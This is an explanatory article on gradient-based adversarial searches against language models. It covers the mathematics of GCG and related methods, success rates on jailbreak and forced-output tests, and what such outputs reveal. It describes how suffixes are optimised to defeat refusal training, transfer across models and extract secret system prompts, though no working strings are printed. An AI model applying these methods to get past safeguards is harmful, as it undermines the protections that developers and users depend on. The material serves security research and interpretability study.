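# Gradient-Based Adversarial Inputs to Language Models and the Explanation of Model Outputs

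## What is an adversarial input, and what would explain an output?

An adversarial input is designed to make a machine-learning model behave in a way its developers did not intend. In image recognition, it may be a photograph that a classifier labels an ostrich because of changes too small for a person to see. For a language model, the input is text, and the adversarial version is often a string of word fragments, brackets and punctuation that nobody would write by hand. Researchers find such strings by automated search. The searches discussed here use the model's gradients, which measure how its output would shift under small changes to the input. An *optimised prompt* is any string that such a search produces, whether or not its purpose is harmful. An *adversarial suffix* is an optimised prompt appended to a user's request to change the response.

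Security is the obvious reason to study these inputs. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason, which is that they show the worst a system can do, even if no one ever attacks it. These inputs also raise a problem about how to explain a model's outputs. People tend to say that a model knew the answer when it answers a plain question correctly, but it is much less clear what an output is evidence of when an unreadable string makes the same model print a sentence that a researcher chose in advance.

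### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a list of numbers, called the token's embedding, and does arithmetic on these lists to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) writes this probability as $p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})$, where $x_{1:n}$ are the $n$ tokens so far. To generate a reply, the software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

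The probability of a longer continuation, $H$ tokens long, is the product of the single steps:

$$p(x_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^{H}p(x_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

The *loss* on a text is the negative logarithm of this product, so a low loss means a probable text. Suppose a model gives "blue" a probability of 0.5 after some prompt, and gives "whale" a probability of 0.02 when it follows the prompt and "blue". The continuation "blue whale" then has a probability of 0.01 and a loss of about 4.6. Perplexity, a common measure of how improbable a text is under a model, is the exponential of the average loss per token, which is 10 here. Unreadable strings usually have a very high perplexity.

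The loss depends on two sets of numbers, the input and the model's weights. There are often billions of weights, which are set during training and then stay the same for every input. A *gradient* gives, for each number in a set, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Training repeatedly computes the gradient for the weights and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss on the training text.

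Adversarial search uses the same calculation as training, but changes the input instead of the weights. The searcher chooses a *target string* (the text, or just the opening words, that the model is to produce) and alters the input to lower the loss on that target. Because the weights stay fixed, a successful search finds an input to which the model would already have responded with this output, though perhaps no one would ever have typed it.

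### The discovery in image classifiers

The idea is older than modern neural networks. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a simple filter and leave the message readable. About a decade later, people were surprised to find that deep networks, which had become very good at recognising objects, had the same weakness in a more extreme form.

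Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image $x$ that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label $l$, and searched for the smallest change $r$ to the pixels that made the network assign $l$ to $x+r$. They report that the search worked for every image they tried, on every network they studied. The network labelled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich", although the average distortion in that set was only about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

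Random noise reduces accuracy far less than distortions chosen by the search. On images of handwritten digits, chosen distortions of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable to people, but the network still classified 51 per cent of them correctly. So the direction of a change, which a gradient can supply, matters far more than its size.

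Szegedy and colleagues also tried their altered digits on other networks. Digits altered to defeat one network caused errors 5.9 per cent of the time in a second network, which had learned from entirely different images. When they amplified the distortions to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for random noise of that strength. This success on a model that the search never used is called *transfer*. There are still competing theories of why it happens and why adversarial examples exist at all. In *Position*, a critical assessment of the field, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call robustness to small changes in an image a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

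### Why text was harder

*Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) gives two reasons why the same method was hard to apply to text. First, there is no obvious way to measure how far a changed sentence is from the original, as there is for images. Second, a pixel can be made one hundredth brighter, but no token lies one hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". The gradient with respect to the embeddings can be computed, but following it leads to points between token embeddings, which generally don't correspond to any token.

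Success is also hard to define, because readers can see every change to a text and one changed word may alter the correct answer. If "good" becomes "bad" in a film review and the classifier's output changes from positive to negative, the classifier has made no mistake. Early methods therefore kept to small edits. *HotFlip* (2017), for example, used gradients to choose which single character to exchange for another to mislead a text classifier.

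Chat models changed the problem because their developers want to prevent certain outputs whatever the input. After its first stage of training, a language model only continues text. Developers then train it further on instructions paired with good responses, and on human judgements of which replies are better (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Part of this later training teaches the model to refuse some requests, and a *jailbreak* is an input that makes it comply with one of them. An attacker doesn't need to keep the alteration small or the text readable, because harmful output is unwanted after any prompt. The distance between sentences is therefore no longer a concern, but the discreteness of tokens is still a problem.

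The user of a chatbot never controls the whole input. The software inserts the user's words into a *chat template*, which usually contains, in order, a system prompt with the developer's general instructions, markers for where the user's turn begins and ends, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The last tokens before the reply therefore belong to the template. This is an obstacle for an adversarial suffix, which has to influence the reply despite the template tokens between them.

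In 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested the two leading text searches of the time, ARCA and GBDA, by letting them change up to thirty tokens to make a model produce a short toxic phrase. Against GPT-2, an old model with no chat or safety training, the better search succeeded up to 84 per cent of the time. Against Vicuna, an open chat model, the same search succeeded at most 8 per cent of the time, and the other about 1 per cent. The lower rates against Vicuna are not enough to show that safety training had worked.

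Their next experiment undermines most of that reassurance, because it shows that the searches often miss solutions that exist. They used brute force to build test cases on GPT-2 that were known to have a solution, then ran the searches on them. ARCA solved 11 per cent and GBDA 3 per cent. With ten times as many tokens to optimise, the rates were still only 31 and 10 per cent. When the same team attacked models that accept images as well as text, and optimised the pixels instead, they obtained the toxic output in every trial. They conjectured that a better text search would succeed too, and later that year Zou and colleagues published one, the Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The discreteness of text still matters. Rando and colleagues judge that searches over tokens remain very inefficient, and that skilled people often write stronger jailbreaks than the algorithms find.

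All gradient-based methods need *white-box* access, which for a language model means having the weights. With *black-box* access, a person can only send inputs and see the outputs, as any customer of a commercial chatbot does. An attacker without the weights can still craft a string on an open model and hope it transfers to the target. Lacking the weights is a bigger problem for a researcher who wants to know why a string works, because most of the relevant evidence is inside the network.

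### Looking inside the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process the input in a stack of layers. The model keeps a list of numbers at every token position, and each layer computes something from that list and adds the result back to it. The numbers the model computes along the way are its *activations*, which, unlike its weights, differ from input to input. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has an ordinary design, with 32 layers and a list of 4,096 numbers at each position.

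*Attention* is the operation that moves information between positions. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, and the network computes how heavily to weigh each one. Only the last position can therefore draw on the entire prompt, and the model computes its prediction of the next token from that position. Any effect of a suffix on the first word of a reply must reach that position by the final layer.

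A *probe* is a small, separate classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from a model's activations, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word they spelled from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

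To find out what the model uses, one has to interfere with it. *Ablation* removes something from the activations, and the researcher watches what happens to the output. The thing removed may be a neuron or, more often in recent work, a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons. If $h$ is the list of activations at some position and $u$ a direction of length one, ablating $u$ replaces $h$ with

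$$h' = h-(u\cdot h)\,u$$

which leaves everything in $h$ untouched except its component along $u$. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) applies this operation to directions that probes have identified, and so checks whether information that a probe can read also affects what the network does.

*Patching* replaces part of a model's activations, whereas ablation deletes it. In an example from Millière and Buckner, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores the activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is". The researcher then repeats the second run with one component's activations copied from the first. If the output changes from "Berlin" to "Paris", that component carries information that helps produce the answer.

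### Three questions in "why did the model say that?"

Researchers can use these tools to look for causal explanations, which identify the parts of the input and the network that brought the output about. Millière and Buckner adopt an interventionist account of causation, on which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, while everything else stays fixed. Exchanging tokens in the prompt tests for causes in the input, while ablation and patching test for causes inside the model.

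Someone who asks why the model said "Paris" may want a different sort of answer, namely that the model has learned the capitals of Europe. This is a claim about knowledge or skill, and it covers more than the single output, since a model that has learned the capitals should also get Berlin right and cope with a rephrased question. Linguists and psychologists distinguish *performance*, what a system does on an occasion, from *competence*, the underlying knowledge or ability that may or may not explain it. Millière and Buckner point out that inferring competence from performance can fail in both directions, because a model may answer well from memorised patterns or answer badly despite having the ability.

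The question can also concern disposition or aim. When we ask a person "why did you say that?", we usually want to know what they were trying to do and whether they generally behave this way. Asking the model does not settle the causal question. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) observes that the model's justification is another output, which it computes from a context that now includes the first answer. The justification may be sensible about the subject matter, but the model has no transparent access to the process that produced the first answer.

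A complete causal account of an output does not by itself make talk of aims unnecessary. A full description of the nerve signals that moved a chess player's hand would not show that she had no plan to attack the bishop. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines arguments that move, roughly, from facts about how a model came to produce a behaviour to the conclusion that no mental capacity is needed to explain it. To assess such an argument, we have to look at what the causal account contains, in particular what determined that the model would produce this output and not another.

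The answers to the three questions can differ widely, as a harmless experiment shows. In *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) chose a sequence of random numbers and used GCG to look for an input that would make Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open chat model from Meta, reply with exactly that sequence. The model answered an ordinary message in conversational English, and the probability of the sequence rounded to 0%. When given an unreadable string of 256 tokens, it printed the numbers every time. The 70-billion-parameter version of the model behaved similarly.

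The causal explanation starts with the string, because supplying it raised the probability of the output from 0 to 100 per cent. The experiment does not show which of the 256 tokens mattered or what they did to the activations. The model's knowledge explains much less. The model could evidently print digits, and its output depended on the context, but it had not learned this sequence as it had learned that Paris is the capital of France. The researchers supplied the information about which numbers to print through the string they searched for.

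The model is disposed to print these numbers when it receives this exact string, in the sense that a glass is disposed to break when it falls on stone. This is true but uninformative. People who ask about a model's dispositions usually mean a tendency that shows up across many ordinary situations and perhaps serves some end. This model's ordinary tendency was to converse. The only aim that helps explain the numbers is the researchers', since if they had picked different numbers, the search would presumably have found a string that made the model print those.

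A user could have gotten the same numbers by typing them and asking the model to repeat them. Rando and colleagues mention "please repeat" requests as attacks so trivial that they reveal no new weakness. In that case, a readable instruction would cause the output, and the model would produce it by copying, because it is generally disposed to do what users ask.

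## How does a gradient-guided search find such a string?

Nearly every string of tokens fails to produce a chosen output, and knowing only that a string failed doesn't help a search choose the next one. The search therefore needs a score that can improve gradually. GCG and its predecessors use the loss on the target string. For example, if the request is "Describe a lighthouse" and the target is "Sure, here is a description of a lighthouse", the model might give the target a probability of one in ten thousand. If replacing one token of the suffix raises that to one in five thousand, the reply will almost certainly stay the same, but the loss falls by about 0.7 and the search can continue from the better string.

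### The objective

Zou and colleagues let the search alter only part of the input $x_{1:n}$, namely the positions of the suffix, which form a set $\mathcal{I}$. If $x^{\star}$ is the target, $H$ tokens long, the task is

$$\min_{x_{\mathcal{I}}}\; L(x_{1:n}),\qquad L(x_{1:n})=-\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})$$

With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes, so nobody can try them all.

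To measure this loss, the software places the target after the input and runs the network once, without generating any text. Because the network predicts a next token at every position, this *forward pass* gives the probability of each target token given the tokens before it. A *backward pass* then works through the same calculation in reverse to produce the gradients. The computing time for a search depends mostly on how many passes it needs.

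Zou and colleagues used complete texts as targets when they tested whether the model could be made to print an exact string. For jailbreaks, they used only an affirmative opening and relied on the model's tendency to continue as it had begun. A request has many acceptable answers, and using a full answer as the target would tie the suffix to one of them. They chose openings that repeat the request because a suffix that amounted to "never mind, tell me a joke" would also make a shorter opening, such as "Sure", more likely.

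### Estimating the effect of every swap

The gradient gives an estimate of how every possible single-token swap would change the loss, all at once and with little compute. Testing each swap directly to find the best one would take 640,000 forward passes for a single improvement, assuming 20 positions and 32,000 possible tokens at each.

To get it, one has to write the choice of token as numbers that can vary smoothly. Let $e_i$ be a list with one entry per vocabulary item, which holds a 1 for the token now at position $i$ and a 0 everywhere else (a *one-hot vector*). Let $E_v$ be the embedding of token $v$. The embedding that enters the network at position $i$ is then

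$$u_i=\sum_{v} e_{i,v}\,E_v$$

With a single 1 in the list, the sum just returns the embedding of the current token. But the formula also accepts fractions. If "cat" and "dog" each have an entry of 0.5, the result is the point halfway between their embeddings. The network can process that point like any other list of numbers, and so the loss has a slope with respect to every entry of $e_i$, including the entries that are now 0. By the chain rule, that slope is

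$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{i,v}}=E_v\cdot\nabla_{u_i}L$$

where $\nabla_{u_i}L$ is the gradient with respect to the embedding at position $i$. Each vocabulary item thus gets a score equal to its own embedding multiplied, entry by entry, with the embedding gradient and summed.

Replacing token $a$ by token $b$ takes 1 away from one entry and adds 1 to another. If the loss were a straight line between the two tokens, it would change by the difference of their scores:

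$$L(a\to b)-L(a)\;\approx\;(E_b-E_a)\cdot\nabla_{u_i}L$$

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni et al., 2026) gives the derivation in this form and notes that the one-hot and embedding versions rank the candidates identically. The term with $E_a$ is the same for every candidate at a position, so it can be dropped when the search only needs to rank the tokens at that position. One forward and one backward pass supply the embedding gradients at all 20 positions, and the remaining computation is multiplication.

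### Why the estimate isn't enough

A gradient describes the slope at one point, and tokens lie well apart from each other. A model with a vocabulary of four tokens and embeddings of two numbers is enough to show what can go wrong. Let the loss for a token at the point $(x,y)$ be

$$L(x,y)=2-x+0.5y+x^2$$

and let the current token, A, lie at $(0,0)$, where the loss is 2. The slope in the $x$ direction is $-1+2x$ and in the $y$ direction 0.5, so the gradient at A is $(-1,\,0.5)$. For token B at $(1,0)$ the estimated loss is $2+(1)(-1)+(0)(0.5)=1$. The same sum for the other candidates gives these figures:

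| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| C | (0.5, −0.5) | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| D | (−1, 0) | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The gradient ranks B first, but moving to B gains nothing because its exact loss is the same as A's. The term $x^2$ is flat at the starting point, so it doesn't affect the gradient there, but at $x = 1$ it cancels all of the predicted improvement. When the search computes each candidate's exact loss, it picks C.

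Choosing by the gradient alone would have selected B and made no progress. Testing every candidate would have found C here with three forward passes, but would take 640,000 per step on a real model. GCG therefore uses the gradient to shortlist candidates, then computes their exact losses to choose among them. With a shortlist of two, it would discard D without testing it, test B and C, and keep C.

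The shortlist can still leave out a good token. In the example, the estimate never overstates the loss, because $x^2$ is never negative. The loss of a real network can also curve downwards, so a token with a poor score could be an excellent choice that the search never tests.

The search must also recompute the gradient after every swap. At C the gradient is $(0,\,0.5)$, and the estimate for each of the other three tokens is 1.75. Their exact losses are 2, 4 and 2, so C is the best token for this position. In a real suffix, the search would look for swaps at other positions that lower the loss, and a change there may make a different token best here.

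### The Greedy Coordinate Gradient algorithm

The name describes the procedure. The search changes one position (a coordinate) at a time, takes the best change it has found at each step without planning ahead (which is what makes it greedy), and uses gradients to decide what to test. As Zou and colleagues published it, one step runs as follows:

1. Compute the loss of the current string and its gradient with respect to the one-hot vector at each position of the suffix.
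2. At each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens whose scores promise the largest fall in the loss.
3. Make $B$ copies of the current string. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all the copies to get their exact losses, and continue from the copy with the lowest.

The main experiments used a suffix of 20 tokens, with $k$ set to 256 and $B$ to 512, and ran the search for 500 steps. The shortlists therefore held 5,120 of the 640,000 possible swaps, and each step tested about a tenth of those, or 0.08 per cent of all the swaps. A full run measured the loss of 256,000 strings, a tiny fraction of the $10^{90}$ possible suffixes. The method can therefore work only if good strings are common enough, or the slopes informative enough, for a short search to find one.

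The loss can rise from one step to the next because the published algorithm doesn't check whether the best copy has a lower loss than the string it came from. If all 512 swaps raise the loss, the search adopts the one that raises it least.

The third step involves chance. Zou and colleagues ran one of their searches twice with different random seeds to get two suffixes for the same purpose. This matters when interpreting a particular token, which may be in the suffix because the model responds to it strongly, or because it was drawn at random and the search found nothing better later.

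### One suffix for many requests

The search described so far fits a suffix to one request. To find one that works on many, Zou and colleagues add up the losses. With requests $q_1,\dots,q_m$, each with its own affirmative opening as the target, and a shared suffix $s$, the quantity to minimise is

$$L_{\text{total}}(s)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}L_j(q_j, s)$$

The algorithm also sums the gradients across requests, so it shortlists tokens that seem likely to lower the total loss. Suppose one request is to describe a lighthouse and another is to name a river. If a swap lowers the loss on the lighthouse request by 0.6 and raises the loss on the river request by 0.2, the total falls by 0.4, and the search may well adopt the swap.

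The algorithm keeps any one request from dominating in two ways. Before adding the gradients, it scales them down to a common maximum length, so that a request with a very steep loss doesn't determine the whole shortlist. It also starts with a single request and adds the next only when the suffix succeeds on all those already included. Zou and colleagues found that adding requests one at a time worked better than starting with the full set.

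Researchers also ran the same sum over several models to look for suffixes that would transfer to systems whose weights they didn't have. The gradient for each position has one entry per vocabulary item, so gradients from different models can be added whenever the models share a vocabulary. Gradients with respect to embeddings can't be added like this because each model has its own embeddings.

### Where the parts came from

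As Zou and colleagues acknowledge, little in GCG was new in 2023. Its method of estimating a swap's effect goes back to *HotFlip*, which applied it to single characters. HotFlip raised the loss on the correct answer to push a classifier away from it, whereas GCG lowers the loss on a chosen answer. In one example, a classifier assigned a news item about the hundredth birthday of the Soweto township to the category World with 57 per cent confidence. Changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P moved the item to Science and Technology with 95 per cent confidence. HotFlip used the estimates to choose which characters to change, and combined several changes using a *beam search*, which keeps a handful of the best partial solutions at every stage instead of only one. The method succeeded on more than 90 per cent of the items, even when success required the classifier to be at least 90 per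 cent confident in the wrong category.

Researchers also use the gradient that HotFlip uses to explain model outputs. To find which words a classifier relied on, they often compute how steeply the output changes with each word. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, presents HotFlip as an example of how closely the two uses are related.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) introduced exact testing in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They looked for a short string that would cause the same error whatever text it was attached to, so they averaged the gradient over a batch of texts, much as GCG later summed it over requests. Their search moved through the positions from left to right, using the linear estimate to shortlist tokens and then comparing the candidates by their actual loss on the batch. Three unrelated words placed before positive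 film reviews reduced a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent. A single word reduced it to 46 per cent, and ten words to 13 per cent.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the method to find prompts that bring out what a language model already knows. Its algorithm picks one position, shortlists the tokens with the highest scores there, runs the model on each and keeps the best. GCG differs only in spreading its tests over all positions instead of choosing one in advance. Zou and colleagues call this a "seemingly minor change". It probably has a large effect because most of the useful swaps at any moment are at a few positions, so AutoPrompt wastes a step when it picks the wrong position.

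### Searching between the tokens

Another way to handle discrete tokens is a *continuous relaxation*, which lets the search move through the points between embeddings, following the gradient in small steps as it would in an image, and converts the result into real tokens at some stage. The simplest version optimises a *soft prompt*, a list of vectors that doesn't correspond to any text. Soft prompts are easy to optimise, but a user can't type them. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which replacing each vector of a trained soft prompt with the nearest token made the prompt perform far worse. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) calls this loss the "projection gap".

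Rounding to the nearest token after every step avoids the gap but creates another problem, which the four-token example shows. Start at A and move each time by a tenth of the gradient. The first step leads to $(0.1,\,-0.05)$. The nearest token is still A, so the rounding undoes the step, and the search stays at A for ever. Wen and colleagues observed this kind of stagnation in older methods, and their own method, PEZ, is designed to prevent it. PEZ keeps two versions of the prompt, a continuous one $P$ and its rounded copy $P'$. It computes the gradient at the copy but applies it to the original:

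$$P'=\mathrm{Proj}(P),\qquad P\leftarrow P-\gamma\,\nabla_{P'}L$$

where $\mathrm{Proj}$ replaces each vector by the nearest token embedding and $\gamma$ is the step size. Small steps can now add up. In the example, $P$ moves to $(0.2,\,-0.1)$, then $(0.3,\,-0.15)$, and at the fourth step reaches $(0.4,\,-0.2)$, which is closer to C than to A. PEZ has found the best token without testing a single swap.

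C happened to lie in that direction. PEZ moves to whichever token is nearest and never checks whether the move lowered the loss. If C were missing from the vocabulary, the search would drift to B, where the gradient points back toward A, and then alternate between A and B, which both have a loss of 2. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024), a comparison of search methods on a harmless task, ran PEZ for 3,000 steps per image and returned the prompt that scored best.

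PEZ does well on tasks of that kind. Wen and colleagues used it to find captions from which an image generator would produce something similar to a given picture. Their eight-token captions did nearly as well as those of a specialised tool that used about 77 tokens and drew on a large bank of artists' names and stock phrases. The captions mixed gibberish with real words, and those for a photograph of a campfire under the night sky included "campfire" and "milkyway". But a picture has many adequate captions, and a roughly right one still produces a similar image.

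In GBDA, the other well-known relaxation, the search adjusts probabilities. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, give each position a probability for every token in the vocabulary and feed the network the average of the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. They adjust the probabilities by ordinary gradient descent, adding random noise with a method called the Gumbel-softmax, which pushes each average towards a single token while keeping it smooth enough to have a gradient. At the end they draw tokens from the probabilities. They also include terms in the loss that keep the altered text fluent and close to the original in meaning. The attack reduced the accuracy of BERT, a language model they had trained to sort news items, from 95.1 to 2.5 per cent.

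The difficulty is that a mixture of tokens can have a lower loss than any of the tokens in it. In the example, an equal mixture of A and B is at $(0.5,\,0)$ and has a loss of 1.75, while A and B each have a loss of 2. A search over mixtures may settle on that point, although no token drawn from it is an improvement. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some samples fail even when the optimisation has gone well, so they draw repeatedly until one succeeds.

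### The 2023 comparison

Zou and colleagues tested whether each of the four methods could make a chat model print a given string. They took 100 strings of offensive or dangerous text from a collection with an average string length of 16 tokens. Each method could choose all 20 tokens of the user's message and had 500 steps to do so. An attempt counted as a success only if the model's output matched the string exactly.

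| Method | How it searches | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | tests swaps at all positions | 88% | 57% |
| AutoPrompt | tests swaps at one position per step | 25% | 3% |
| PEZ | follows a continuous prompt, rounded to tokens | 0% | 0% |
| GBDA | adjusts probabilities over tokens | 0% | 0% |

(One sentence of the paper puts GCG's rate on Llama-2 at 55 per cent, but the results table and the overview both have 57.)

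GCG and AutoPrompt used the same shortlist length and the same number of tests per step, so the gap between them is good evidence that the choice of positions matters. The zeros for PEZ and GBDA are weaker evidence against relaxation, because these methods used less computation. Each worked on 16 strings at once, which takes 16 forward and 16 backward passes per step, while GCG made 512 forward passes and one backward pass. If a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward one, PEZ and GBDA used roughly a tenth of GCG's computation per step. They also made some progress that an exact-match score doesn't count. On Vicuna, the average final loss was 2.3 for PEZ and 2.9 for GBDA, compared with 0.5 for AutoPrompt and 0.1 for GCG.

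The gap between the two swap-based methods, GCG and AutoPrompt, is smaller on a less demanding test that counts any attempt to answer a harmful request as a success. On Vicuna, suffixes made for single requests worked 99 per cent of the time with GCG, 95 per cent with AutoPrompt, 11 per cent with PEZ and 4 per cent with GBDA. On Llama-2, the rates were 56 per cent for GCG, 45 per cent for AutoPrompt and 0 for the two relaxations, PEZ and GBDA. A weak optimiser may be enough when a model is easy to attack, in which case the success rate reflects the model more than the search.

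Shared suffixes worked better than suffixes made for individual requests, which is harder to explain. A single GCG suffix, optimised on 25 requests together, worked on 88 per cent of those requests on Llama-2 and on 84 per cent of 100 new ones. When GCG made a separate suffix for each request, it succeeded on 56 per cent. Perhaps optimising for a single target produces tokens that raise the probability of those particular opening words and do little else, whereas a suffix optimised on 25 requests has to change something they have in common.

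### What later work changed

Both chat models in that comparison date from 2023, and researchers have since reworked most parts of the method. To make it faster, Ciosek and colleagues replaced the backward pass with a prediction. They recorded internal activations and true gradients during a set of GCG runs, fitted a linear formula that predicts the gradients from the activations, and used the predictions to draw up the shortlists. The search still used exact losses to choose which swap to adopt. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests for testing models, the search succeeded against Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from 2024, 50.9 per cent of the time with predicted gradients and 49.4 per cent with true ones. Against Llama-2 the figures were 19.4 and 17.2 per cent. These differences are within the margin of error, and the modified search processed 1.5 to 3 times as many prompts in the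 same time. So the gradients can be fairly inaccurate without much harm to the search, as one would expect if they are used only to get enough useful tokens onto the shortlist. Researchers have to refit the formula for each model and kind of request.

Their runs lasted only 25 steps, so these rates can't be compared with those from 2023. Ciosek and colleagues also tried suffixes of random tokens, without any search, and these succeeded 8.1 per cent of the time against Llama-2. Ordinary GCG succeeded 17.2 per cent of the time in this short run, so nearly half of its success could have come from adding any string of nonsense. On Qwen2.5-3B, random strings succeeded only 5.9 per cent of the time, and the search clearly made the difference. Against Qwen3-4B, a model from 2025, GCG succeeded on 5 per cent of the HarmBench requests and on none of those in a second collection.

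The optimised tokens don't have to go at the end of the request. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG on 100 harmful requests, with the tokens placed either before or after the request. Neither position was better on all five models. On Qwen2.5-7B, strings at the front succeeded 60 per cent of the time and those at the end 45 per cent, while on Mistral-7B the figures were 71 and 94 per cent. They then moved each finished string to the opposite end and counted a success if it worked in either place. For strings optimised at the front, this raised the success rate on Vicuna from 83 to 99 per cent. Some increase was expected, because a second attempt can't lower the rate, but many of these strings evidently don't need to be in the exact position they were optimised for.

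*Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives* returns to relaxation with Soft-GCG, which uses the same Gumbel-softmax technique as GBDA and runs 33 times faster than standard GCG with a higher success rate. The zero scores of relaxation methods in 2023 therefore reflected particular implementations and budgets. One version of the new search also changes the objective. Instead of making a chosen opening more probable, it looks for tokens that weaken the *refusal direction*, a direction in the model's activations that tracks whether the model is about to refuse. Smaller models remained vulnerable to these methods and larger ones resisted them, but the tests used a limited amount of computation. When a search fails on a large model, the model may have no such strings or the search may have stopped too early, and the failure alone does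 not show which.

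## What can such strings make a model say, and how reliably?

Most work on optimised prompts concerns jailbreaks, but the search works the same way for a harmless target. Geiping and colleagues used GCG, with small variations, to make Llama-2-7B-chat swear at users, assert falsehoods, end a conversation at once, and write replies averaging about 6,000 tokens, compared with its usual 128. In another test, the model played a car dealer's chatbot with repeated instructions never to give refunds, and a string of 64 tokens made it promise a refund in every trial. They also found strings that made the model refuse to answer regardless of the text that came before them.

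Some of these strings had no fixed target. The researchers optimised one string on many system prompts together to make the model recite its system prompt, which it had been instructed to keep secret. The string then worked about 90 per cent of the time on system prompts they had not used in the search.

The random numbers mentioned earlier are the purest case of forced output, because they are neither harmful nor likely. Geiping and colleagues sampled 50 replies to the 256-token string, and all 50 contained the complete 15-digit number. Longer numbers needed longer strings, perhaps disproportionately longer ones, but luck affects each search too much for the results to settle the exact relationship. If the string does have to grow faster than the target, it will eventually fill the model's context window, the longest input the model can process, and this limits how much text anyone can force.

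Forcing the opening of a reply doesn't guarantee control over the rest. After some of the forced insults, the models generated text asking why the user was saying such things, as if the user had written the insult.

### Eight hundred chosen sentences

A 256-token string gives a search many combinations to try. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) tested how often a short prompt can make a model produce an ordinary sentence. They collected 800 targets, 200 from each of four sources: the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles, news headlines, the first sentences of corporate emails, and toxic statements from AdvBench, which Andy Zou and colleagues compiled for the original GCG tests. For each target, they ran GCG for 1,000 steps on a 20-token prompt, using four chat models. The models always generated the most probable next token, and an attempt succeeded only if the reply contained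 the target word for word.

| Model | Wikipedia | News | Email | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama-2-13B | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

One successful target was a sentence describing Hennepin Avenue as a major street in Minneapolis. Llama-2-7B produced the sentence after an unreadable prompt, then added that the avenue was a significant road and a major transportation artery. The model continued as it normally would after such a sentence.

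Success rates were much lower for longer targets. For targets of up to ten tokens, the rate was 91 per cent on Vicuna-7B and 71 per cent on Llama-2-7B. For targets of more than 22 tokens, it fell below 20 and 10 per cent respectively. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the prompt mainly influences the first few tokens, since each later token also depends on the text the model has just produced. Part of the fall would occur even if later tokens were no harder to get right. If every token had a 95 per cent chance of being correct, a ten-token sentence would succeed 60 per cent of the time and a 22-token sentence 32 per cent. Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised Llama-2-7B's success rate from 40 to 67 per cent on Wikipedia sentences and from 29 to 47 per cent on headlines.

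When the targets were random tokens, GCG succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. Cherepanova and Zou read this as evidence that a model is harder to steer towards text to which it assigns a low probability. That may be right for a given amount of searching, but later work suggests that models can be made to produce random strings. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new search algorithms and compared them with 33 existing ones, using prompts of 15 tokens to force ten random tokens from Qwen2.5-7B. The best new algorithm reduced the average loss on the practice targets to 0.12, which, as the paper defines the loss, corresponds to a probability of roughly 89 per cent for an entire target.

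The successful prompts in *Talking Nonsense* were fragile. Removing or replacing a single token made over 70 per cent of them fail, and changing two or more made over 90 per cent fail. Shuffling at least four tokens disabled over 95 per cent, and deleting the punctuation disabled 97 per cent of the prompts for the Llama-2 models. By contrast, many of the jailbreak strings that Eddoubi and colleagues moved from one end of a request to the other still worked, probably because a jailbreak can succeed with many different replies, while an exact-match target allows only one.

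The last experiment used a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. Cherepanova and Zou wrote 60 target sentences containing facts from the books. GCG made the original model produce 66 per cent of them and the fine-tuned model 36 per cent, so fine-tuning made the sentences harder to elicit but not impossible. The 36 per cent does not necessarily show that the fine-tuned model still knew the books, because a search can also make a model output a random number.

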